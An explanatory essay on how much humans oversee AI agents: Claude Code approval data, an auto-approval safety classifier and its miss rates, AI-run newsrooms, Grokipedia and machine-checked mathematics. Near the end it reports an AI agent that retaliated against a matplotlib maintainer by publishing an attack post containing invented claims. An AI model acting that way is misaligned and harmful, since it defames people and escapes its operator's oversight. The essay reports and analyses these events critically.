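Coding tools record when a person approves an action and when they stop the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default at the time, Claude Code kept the user in the loop by asking for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users could also switch on full automatic approval and choose whether to watch the agent work.

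Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, over 40 per cent did. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

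Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It grew smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic infers that users were also becoming more trusting or more ambitious. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may partly explain the change, and people may also have gone back from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work. In later data, jellyfishresearch's *AI Agent Autonomy* found that the top 0.1 per cent of agents ran for more than an hour, and that over 80 per cent of long turns had little supervision.

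Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, a shift from being in the loop to being on the loop. A less favourable interpretation is that many experienced users have stopped checking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

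The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for Anthropic's interpretation than it appears. Users who approve each action individually can refuse a bad one when asked, so they have little need to interrupt. With automatic approval on, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent. Interruptions could therefore rise even if total checking fell. Users also interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17 per cent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

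The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication five months later averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. If so, part of the rise in automatic approval reflects who stayed rather than changes in users' habits.

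The view that some of the trust was deserved has better support. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so an error that both the agent and its judge missed would count as a success.

Anthropic also examined single actions by agents that its customers had built, and found that people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each one becomes impractical. Claude Code partly made up for the reduced oversight by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted. These requests help only when the agent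 recognises that it is unsure, so they do not catch errors it makes confidently.

### What people decide and what they leave to the agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but 20 per cent of decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average. If experienced users interrupt 9 per cent of turns, as in the earlier study, they interrupt about once every 110 actions.

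The agent also writes an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The typical turn lasts under a minute, so a user who keeps up with the agent cannot be reading all of its output, though much of it may not need reading. In sessions where the user seemed expert, and so best able to check the work, the agent wrote about 3,200 words per instruction, compared with 600 for novices.

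A supervisor's knowledge still seems to help. By Anthropic's strictest measure, which requires evidence such as passing tests, 15 per cent of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for intermediate users and above. The comparison adjusts for the kind of task and its estimated value. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a supervisor may not need to be a leading expert. But these users wanted a result from the agent, so the finding may not apply to editors who approve other people's drafts.

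### Permission requests that software now answers

By August 2026 users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented. This fits a division in which people are more involved in planning than in execution. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

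A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of requests if 3 in 100 deserved refusal. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which is stronger evidence of approval fatigue than Yan's 11-minute experiment could provide. However, the testers might have taken more care if they had been working on their own projects.

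Anthropic uses an AI classifier instead of the user's approval to decide whether to allow each of the agent's actions. The classifier became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code subscriptions in August, and Anthropic announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. It blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to approve actions again.

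Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot sway it towards a bad decision. An early version still let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic warns against using the classifier to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

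In the test with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The sample also leaves out any harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

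Other developers have made similar changes. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, now turns on a classifier by default for new users. The classifier can open the files that a command would run before judging the command. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that it blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7 per cent of chats. OpenAI's Codex also hands approval to a separate reviewing agent when an action would cross a set boundary, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

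These classifiers check whether an action is permitted and safe, not whether the work is good. A similar classifier in a newsroom could stop an agent from deleting the archive or emailing a confidential source's name. But its criteria would not rule out posting an article that gives the wrong boundary for a boil-water notice, because posting articles is the agent's job.

### The load on code review

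Once software answers an agent's permission requests, a person's main chance to judge the work may come at the end, when the agent submits its finished changes, called a pull request. Anthropic reports that engineers on one Adobe team receive finished pull requests from an agent that builds and checks web pages for more than 90 countries. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, agents work overnight and submit pull requests for people to review in the morning.

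This arrangement interrupts people less often but gives them more to review at once. Anthropic found that, among business customers who adopted the classifier, people using it submitted about 25 per cent more pull requests. The classifier may not have caused the whole increase, since keen users may have been more productive anyway. With the same reviewers and hours, such an increase would cut the time available for each pull request by a fifth. Waits for review were already growing in 2025 in the public projects that Yu and colleagues studied.

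Reviewers can cope by relying on evidence other than the code. Osmani describes checking as shifting from people towards evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests, screenshots and steps for reproducing a fault. A screenshot of the finished page is quick to check and may reveal a mistake that is hard to see in the code. Wang and colleagues argued that tests written by the agent are not independent evidence, so reviewers could write a few tests before the agent starts. This takes time, but it happens in the part of the job where people still make most of the decisions.

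### What usage records leave out

A log records that a user clicked to approve a request. It may also record how long the request was on the screen and whether the user opened the file, but these records don't establish whether the user understood the file. People approved 97 per cent of requests in Anthropic's records of ordinary use, but only the planted commands revealed how many dangerous requests they would miss.

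It is just as hard to tell from the records whether a person was present. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 73 per cent of its customers' agent actions, but Claude made that classification and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, which probably makes the figure too high. The figure may also miss some human involvement, because a customer might have someone review the results later in a system that Anthropic cannot see. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying records to check.

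Missed harm is even harder to count. Anthropic classed only 0.8 per cent of actions, or 8,000 in every million, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The records do not show how many of these were mistakes. Anthropic also could not observe whether people used the code from a session, and the session's records would not show a bug that surfaced months later in another company's product.

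Programming may also be a favourable case. It accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's customer data, while no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers can run code, compare versions and restore the old one, so they have good reason to let an agent continue and then inspect the result themselves. Anthropic expects the change from approving to monitoring to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

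## Case reports of publishing with little or no human review

Some publishers let software publish articles that no person has read, even though they can't take an article back from people who have read it. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026), a report for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, describes several "AI-native" newsrooms, which built their work around AI agents from the start. Jindex.ai, a database run by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya, lists about 30 of them worldwide.

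That number is best read as a minimum, because the database can only include outlets that somebody has noticed. Some are easy to notice because they are open about using AI. Sicilia Today's *La redazione* introduces 24 AI "editorial agents", each with a name, a portrait and a beat, and The Machine Herald has a rule that no human can publish directly to the site. A publisher that hides its use of AI would be much harder to notice.

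### Redazione Zero

Redazione Zero is an Italian general-news site. Its publisher, the software developer Emilio Salmeri, does not select, review or approve any article before it appears. Every morning two agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI gather news independently, and automated checks filter what they find. The system then selects the stories and writes them under a public editorial charter. Separate AI verifiers check the facts and block an article if they find a problem. Finally, an AI editor writes an editorial explaining the day's choices.

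The charter forbids crime and court reporting, medical advice and information about doses, and requires that no child be identifiable. Salmeri told Kahn that the strictest rules apply where his own responsibility is greatest. Banning court reporting removes most of the articles in which a false accusation could appear, without a verifier having to recognise each accusation as false. Software still has to sort the stories correctly, though, and a minister's resignation over an alleged bribe is both a political story and a crime story.

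Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* that Salmeri gets involved after publication and makes the final decision on corrections and withdrawals. "The system writes, but it does ..." Salmeri said. Readers can challenge an article and get a response within 48 hours. The site has published four corrections, including one for a misinterpreted fact-check. The verifiers missed all four errors, and any error that no reader notices will probably stay on the site.

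The daily editorial gives readers an explanation of why these stories were chosen over others, which Mr. Gates's readers never had. But a model writes it after the selection, and it may not match how the selecting agents chose.

### RuntimeWire

The technology entrepreneur Ryan Merket founded RuntimeWire, an American site covering start-ups and AI, in May 2026. Its best-known story was about a surprise talk OpenAI gave in August at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's own AI agents. Merket, who was not there, saw an OpenAI executive's post about the conference and fed the transcript of the live stream to his agents, according to WIRED. The agents compared it with official materials and existing records of the incident, and the first version of the story went live about six minutes later. WIRED, which had reporters in the room, published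 more than three hours after that.

Merket found the source, recognised the news and judged that the public record was strong enough to publish, although people have retold this as a scoop by AI. The agents sped up the research and writing. Ingram, in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*, puts the article at about 1,500 words, which would take just over six minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The first version may have been shorter, but Merket still had little time to check it himself, because the six minutes also included the agents' research and writing.

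Merket is usually less involved than this. The agents find, draft, edit and fact-check stories, generate images and promote the result. He usually reads a story before it is published, but if the agents determine that it poses few legal risks, the AI editor publishes it and he reads it afterwards. In his email to journalists, as Ingram quotes it, he described "a human editor making the final call", which is true only of some stories, and software determines which ones. Because that decision depends on legal risk rather than accuracy, an article that misstates the size of a start-up's funding round could easily be published before he reads it, since the error is unlikely to bring a lawsuit.

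RuntimeWire's figures suggest that Merket could read every article before publication. The site published 1,627 articles in its first 11 weeks, or about 21 a day. One person could review that many in three and a half hours at ten minutes each, the pace of the editor in the 480-article example. Choosing the articles by hand would take far more people, because they were 2.3 per cent of 71,796 stories. Reviewing all of those, more than 930 a day, would take about 19 editors at the same pace. Ingram calls these stories "written", although the agents may only have screened most of them.

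The volume explains why software selects the stories, but not why some are published unread. This fits Feng and colleagues' point that autonomy is a design choice. Publishing stories unread saves time and money. RuntimeWire costs about $100 a day to run, less than $5 an article, and a paid editor working three and a half hours could easily double the daily cost. Merket once ran the site from his phone while camping in a national park, in a week when it published over 80 articles.

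WIRED found a typing error in the subheading of the Black Hat story and thought it strange that the story focused on the agents rebuilding a message board rather than on their having created one. Ingram thought the story clear, comprehensive and better than many by human technology reporters. WIRED had just lost a race to RuntimeWire, which may have made it a harsher critic, but its complaint about emphasis is a good one. A verifier that compares each sentence with the transcript won't catch an odd emphasis, because every sentence may be true.

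Merket puts his own name on every article and told Kahn that a wrong or unfair story "is my problem to fix". He has also withdrawn several accurate scoops because the start-ups concerned asked him to, telling WIRED, "Founder to founder, it's like, I get it." His control of the final step left readers with less information. A reporter who had worked on one of those stories might have objected or taken it elsewhere. That ability is a small example of the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose when institutions no longer need them.

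### Outlets that add a score or an editor

Moj Kraj covers more than 124 Croatian localities from over 2,000 sources. Its developer, Tihomir Jauk, uses software to score each draft on neutrality and other factors, and only 20 to 30 of roughly 100 drafts a day score high enough to be published. On average, each locality gets an article about every five days. How much this filter helps depends on what the score measures. A neutral article can still give the wrong date for a council meeting, and a true account of a scandal may score badly because the facts reflect badly on one side.

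Other small outlets have a person review more of the work. The Tucson Daily Brief in Arizona automatically publishes routine items from news feeds, but its founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits and fact-checks every draft about a town hall meeting. He considers these drafts about 90 per cent ready, but the remaining corrections could be as minor as punctuation or as serious as which way the council voted. At *Journal Métro* in Montreal, the editor-in-chief, Olivier Robichaud, is the only human employee and verifies every AI draft before publication.

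| Outlet | Who selects? | Who writes? | Who checks and releases? | Who rules on corrections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redazione Zero | AI agents, under a charter | AI agents | AI verifiers can block; otherwise automatic | The publisher |
| RuntimeWire, Black Hat story | Merket | AI agents | AI agents checked; Merket made the decision | Merket |
| RuntimeWire, stories judged low in legal risk | AI agents | AI agents | An AI editor | Merket, who reads them afterwards |
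| Moj Kraj | Software | AI system | An automated score sets the threshold | Not reported |
| Tucson Daily Brief, routine items | News feeds | Software, from the feeds | Automatic | Not reported |
| Tucson Daily Brief, town halls | Not reported | AI system | De Leon | Not reported |
| *Journal Métro* | Not reported | AI system | Robichaud | Not reported |

Larger publishers seem more cautious. Mediahuis, a European newspaper group, is testing a chain in which one AI agent scans feeds from parliament, another drafts the copy, and others check the facts and look for legal problems. A human editor reviews the output and makes the final decision, according to Aspen Digital. Mediahuis has far more to lose from a libel suit than a site that costs $100 a day to run, and it already employs editors.

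### What the corrections leave out

Nobody has independently audited the accuracy of these outlets, or scored them against reference answers as Kraishan and colleagues did with their experimental newsrooms. The accounts of how the outlets work come mostly from their founders, and Abu-Fadel's summary of Kahn's report is itself an AI draft that people edited.

RuntimeWire had issued three corrections in nearly 2,000 stories by August, about one in 650. That figure includes only errors that someone spotted, reported and persuaded the publisher to correct, so it is not an error rate. Newspapers staffed entirely by people correct few of their errors. The journalism researcher Scott Maier found in 2007 that ten American dailies had corrected only 23 of 1,220 articles in which their own news sources had identified factual errors. If RuntimeWire corrected the same share, its three corrections would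 imply about 160 faulty articles, but the true number could be much lower or higher. To find out, reporters would have to check random samples of articles from RuntimeWire and a similar human-staffed site in the same way, including by telephoning the people named.

*A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*, a blog post, repeated a false story that a media start-up had shut down 47 weekly newspapers in Alabama. The story came from The Editorial, a site that appears to be entirely AI-generated. After a reader warned the blogger, the blogger found that some of the newspapers still seemed to exist and that The Editorial's journalists might not be real. The blogger added a correction and acknowledged the irony, but could not establish who was behind the site, whereas Redazione Zero and RuntimeWire each have a named person to whom readers can complain.

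### An encyclopaedia that judged its own corrections

Grokipedia went further than Redazione Zero by also using software to handle complaints. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the encyclopaedia on 27 October 2025, with articles written by its language model, Grok. Readers could propose changes but, unlike on Wikipedia, could not edit articles directly. Grok gave feedback on the proposals and decided whether to accept them.

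A reader who objected to an article's source was therefore appealing to the model that had used it. If Grok had misjudged the source's reliability, it was likely to misjudge the objection too. Salmeri's rule that the system does not judge its own conduct avoids this problem, but it takes up his time.

Few readers proposed edits to Grokipedia. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) counted 876,250 page addresses soon after the launch and 13,116 proposed edits in the first four weeks. The proposals came from 4,506 people and concerned 4,730 pages, or about one page in 185. Only 104 proposals were recorded during one ten-day period, probably because xAI had restricted the feature or had recorded the edits late, so readers may have wanted more changes than the total suggests. But even several times as many proposals would have left nearly all the pages without a human objection. Lawfare, which covers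 law and national security, has since reported that Grokipedia's model stopped reviewing proposed edits in April 2026.

Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, an investigation for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, found that Grokipedia had often lifted articles almost entirely from Wikipedia, and that entries were error-prone and badly sourced where they differed. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the two encyclopaedias in full and also found much of Grokipedia highly derivative. But Grokipedia's articles were longer and cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors class as "generally unreliable" or have blacklisted, with dozens of citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. Among entries on controversial topics, 85.5 per cent cited at least one generally unreliable source and 21.7 per cent a blacklisted one.

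The 85.5 per cent sounds worse than it may be, because a longer list of references has more chances to include a bad one. If each reference independently has probability p of being unreliable, the chance that an article with n references has at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1 per cent, this comes to 39 per cent for an article with 50 references and 87 per cent for one with 200. Wikipedia's editors also compiled the list of unreliable sources, which favours Wikipedia in the comparison. Neither point excuses the citations to Stormfront. The researchers also used ratings by outside scholars, and Grokipedia's sources scored poorly on those too.

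Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, sorted almost 60,000 sources from 72 matched pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles into eight categories. Grokipedia relied less on academic work than Wikipedia did, and more on user-generated material and the websites of civic organisations. This matters most to readers who can't judge a claim themselves and must rely on its source.

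In a more recent comparison, researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin started from the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia entries and matched 17,790 of them with Grokipedia articles. Digital Watch's *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds* describes two distinct groups of Grokipedia articles, one that closely resembled the Wikipedia entries and one that differed greatly in content and structure. The political differences were concentrated in sensitive topics, where Grokipedia drew on more right-leaning news sources, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026). Grokipedia's articles also had fewer references per 1,000 words, though they could still have more references overall.

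Someone could easily miss this result by checking only ten Grokipedia articles on chemistry or football, which might all be near-copies of Wikipedia, and conclude that the site was reliable. The studies give good evidence about where Grokipedia gets its information but much weaker evidence about how often it is wrong, because a source's politics don't determine whether an article is accurate, and the most-edited topics are unusually prominent and disputed.

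### Community Notes

X, the social media platform that Musk also owns, keeps human review in Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. In July 2025 X began letting developers connect AI systems that write notes too, but people still rate them. A note appears under a post only if enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

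The published scoring method tries to explain each rating by

rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

Software finds the helpfulness scores and viewpoints that best fit all the ratings. It infers people's viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, without asking about their politics. X generally shows a note if its helpfulness score is 0.4 or more.

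In a simple example, the average rating is 0.3, and two equal groups of raters have viewpoints of +1 and −1 and don't differ in leniency. If the first group gives a note 1 and the second gives it 0, the best fit is a helpfulness of 0.2 and a slant of 0.5, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. The note stays hidden, even if the first group's enthusiasm brought it many votes. If both groups give a note 0.9, its slant is zero, its helpfulness is 0.6, and X shows it. The real method also pulls all these values towards zero, so that a few ratings can't produce an extreme score.

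This keeps people in the loop without relying on one tired editor. An AI writer can't approve its own note, and notes that please only one side have no effect, however many there are. Agreement between opponents doesn't prove a note is correct, because people with different politics can share a misconception, just as the Cologne theologians shared Kramer's belief in witches.

Ratings are also limited. If AI writers doubled the number of notes and volunteers gave the same number of ratings, the average note would get half as many. More notes would wait for a verdict or never get one, while the posts they corrected kept spreading. Delaying notes protects against a lack of review, as do Naito's cap and the Gradient Institute's maximum load.

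### Advertisements that clicks evaluate

The whole pipeline is more automated in online advertising than in news. In systems like Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+, an advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and some material. The software can write more headlines, generate or alter images, combine them into many versions, bid for ad space and choose who sees each version. It then shows the successful versions more often.

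Exaggerated headlines can win here, as they did when software ranked news headlines by clicks. Suppose a heating company's software tests two headlines, each on 10,000 people. "Most homes save 5 to 10 per cent" gets 200 clicks and "Save up to 40 per cent" gets 300, so the software moves most of the budget to the second, though nobody has compared either claim with heating bills. The second headline may be literally true if one customer in 5,000 saved that much.

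A click, like a Community Notes rating, is a human response, but people who click do not know that they are evaluating anything, and they click before they know whether the claim is true. An advertiser can improve the signal by counting purchases instead, or better still, purchases that customers do not return, but the software learns more slowly from these because they take longer to collect.

Platforms run separate checks for fraud and banned products, mostly with software. How much these checks catch depends on the threshold the company sets. Reuters reported in November 2025, from internal documents, that Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspicious advertisers below that threshold. Meta said that the documents gave a selective view. On this account, incentives were part of the problem, because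 a stricter threshold would have cost Meta revenue from honest advertisers as well as dishonest ones. More accurate software would reduce that conflict but not remove it.

### AI output as a source for other AI systems

Nicholas Diakopoulos, who runs the Computational Journalism Lab at Northwestern University, told WIRED that he saw little sign of an audience for AI-written news sites. But he suspects that some of their material will reach people through tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. In tests on four topics, he and a colleague found that these tools brought up AI-written sources 16 per cent of the time.

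Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports that other companies' AI products have begun to cite Grokipedia. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of sources and shows its citations so that users can judge them. The citations help a user who opens the link and knows what Grokipedia is. But someone who sees ChatGPT and Grokipedia agree might mistake them for independent sources when one has copied the other.

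The Black Hat story went through a similar sequence within days. Ingram notes that Citybiz, a site that publishes press releases for a fee, put out its own AI-written version. He asks whether this is any worse than human technology writers rewriting each other's stories, which they have always done. It may not be worse for a single article, but a program working only from the first article cannot discover that article's errors, whereas a human rewriter might find them by phoning someone.

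### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had turned down its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he explains that a surge of poor contributions from coding agents had made it hard for maintainers to keep up, so they required every contribution to have a human in the loop who could show that they understood the change. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, submitted code without a human in the loop, and Shambaugh closed the request.

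The agent then researched him and published a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused him of prejudice, claimed he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as facts. A second post listed what the agent had "learned", including that research into a person's record can be used as a weapon. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

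The maintainers' rule kept the agent's code out of matplotlib. It had no effect on the blog, because the agent had its own website and could post there without anyone's approval.

Shambaugh thought it more than likely that nobody had told the agent to attack him. He pointed out that people set up agents with OpenClaw, the free software behind this one, and leave them to run for days. Later that month the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In the account Shambaugh published, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and admitted to supervising it very little. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. The agent's personality file, which the operator shared, included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it believed it was right.

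The operator's denial doesn't prove that the agent acted alone, because an anonymous person has good reason to deny ordering an attack. The personality file makes the denial more believable, since its instructions could plausibly lead to such a post without a specific order. The file also makes the operator more responsible. Wiener warned that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine, and his warning applies closely to someone who tells an agent never to back down and then stops reading what it writes.

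Ars Technica, a technology news site with human reporters and editors, made a related mistake when it covered the case. Its article included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article after he pointed out that he had never said them. A person was in a position to check the quotations and could have done so with one email to Shambaugh.

Shambaugh knew of no earlier case of this kind outside a laboratory. AI agents run by OpenAI have also posted thousands of messages on a public wiki. One well-documented case is enough to prove that agents can publish material nobody approved, but such cases are a poor guide to how often it happens. OpenClaw had already reached hundreds of thousands of personal computers when Shambaugh wrote his post, so one known attack could mean that such behaviour is very rare. It could also mean that most targets never find the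 post attacking them, or have no blog to describe it on. Measuring the frequency would require taking a random sample of running agents and reading everything they published. No single company has the records to do that, because the agents run on their owners' computers.

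## Mathematics and science: where checking can be automated and where it cannot

Mathematics is the main field in which a program can establish that a claim is true, because a proof checker can test whether each step of a proof follows from what came before. An AI verifier can compare a news story with its source, but no program can establish that the story is true.

### How a proof checker works

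Mathematicians mostly use Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can follow them. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. Suppose m = a + a and n = b + b. To prove the claim, the author has to supply a number c for which m + n = c + c, and offers c = a + b. Lean then checks that

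(a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b),

which follows from the rules for rearranging a sum. If the author had offered a + b + 1, the two sides would differ by 2 and Lean would reject the proof.

Longer proofs work the same way. Each step has to follow from the axioms, the definitions or theorems that Lean has already accepted. Mathematicians have collected many checked results in a shared library, Mathlib, which new proofs can build on (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). A small core program does the final checking by fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof sounds or whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote it. An AI judge might accept a faulty step because it shares the writer's misconceptions, but Lean rejects any step that breaks its rules.

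Lean can still have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, mentions a recent flaw in the core program and warns that there could be others. A proof can also assume the result it is supposed to prove, by adding it as a new axiom, so a careful reader lists the axioms the proof uses.

Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the statement it proves is the one its author meant. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, in which the code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody could prove it. Accidentally adding a condition that no number can meet would be more dangerous, because the statement would then be trivially true and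 Lean would accept a proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

### 4,000 problems and 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, and the model had solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

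People did little of the writing. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt given to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing time at the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate to cost $100 to $1,000. By contrast, people worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts for ten results announced in August, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

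About 45 per cent of the October papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers without Lean code a day after their release because of a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other papers that needed repairs, which they regard as normal for research at this level.

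People had had only a day to look, so three withdrawals in 722 can't be treated as an error rate. The case does show how an error spreads when papers rely on each other. Another result in the release, about which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two more new papers. If each of three such papers independently had a 95 per cent chance of being right, the final result would have about an 86 per cent chance (0.95³). A complete Lean proof removes this problem because it has to include everything the result depends on.

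In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) criticizes OpenAI for explaining so little. He complains that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate, which is wrong, since OpenAI published the number of problems attempted. His better point is that the success may depend on working in a field where a program can verify the answers. If so, it would be a poor guide to how an AI system would do in history or medicine.

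### Statements, importance and understanding

Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Four days after the release, nobody had done this, according to Leech and colleagues. In November, Xena reported that people had still not run all the necessary tests on many of the papers, though it saw no reason to expect failures. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" might well have assumed that it did.

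The amount of human work now depends on the length of the statement instead of the length of the proof, which can save a lot of time. One paper in the release takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out. The result's formal statement uses Mathlib's own definition of the function and is nine lines long, which an expert can read in a few minutes.

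Other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom used AI to produce a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. Its formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena reports no known claim that anyone has checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, because a wrongly defined group would probably have made the theorem false. This is fairly strong evidence for a classification, which has to list every case, but it would not reveal a definition that made the theorem easier to prove.

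Even running the check can be difficult. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean code it had generated to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

The same distinction applies to OpenAI's six December papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture holds that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also claims in the papers that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the Lean-checked proof doesn't cover that claim.

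Lean can't determine whether a theorem is worth knowing. Leech and colleagues note that the release includes 90 of the "top 500" open problems, but AI systems drew up that ranking. Mathematicians can dispute the ranking, and they will have to if prizes, jobs and research money are going to depend on the results.

Understanding takes the most time. An expert who needed two weeks to absorb each manuscript would need almost 28 years of continuous work to read all 722. A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which OpenAI consulted, published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The report starts from the traditional rule that authors must understand and verify their own argument and take full responsibility for it. When nobody yet understands a result, the group recommends that the company formalise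 the proof where possible, publish the prompts and the failures, and fund the work of understanding it without directing that work.

OpenAI followed some of this advice. It promised to fund workshops and conferences, but published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Constantin reports in *OpenAI maths release* (2026) that the group's mathematicians called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

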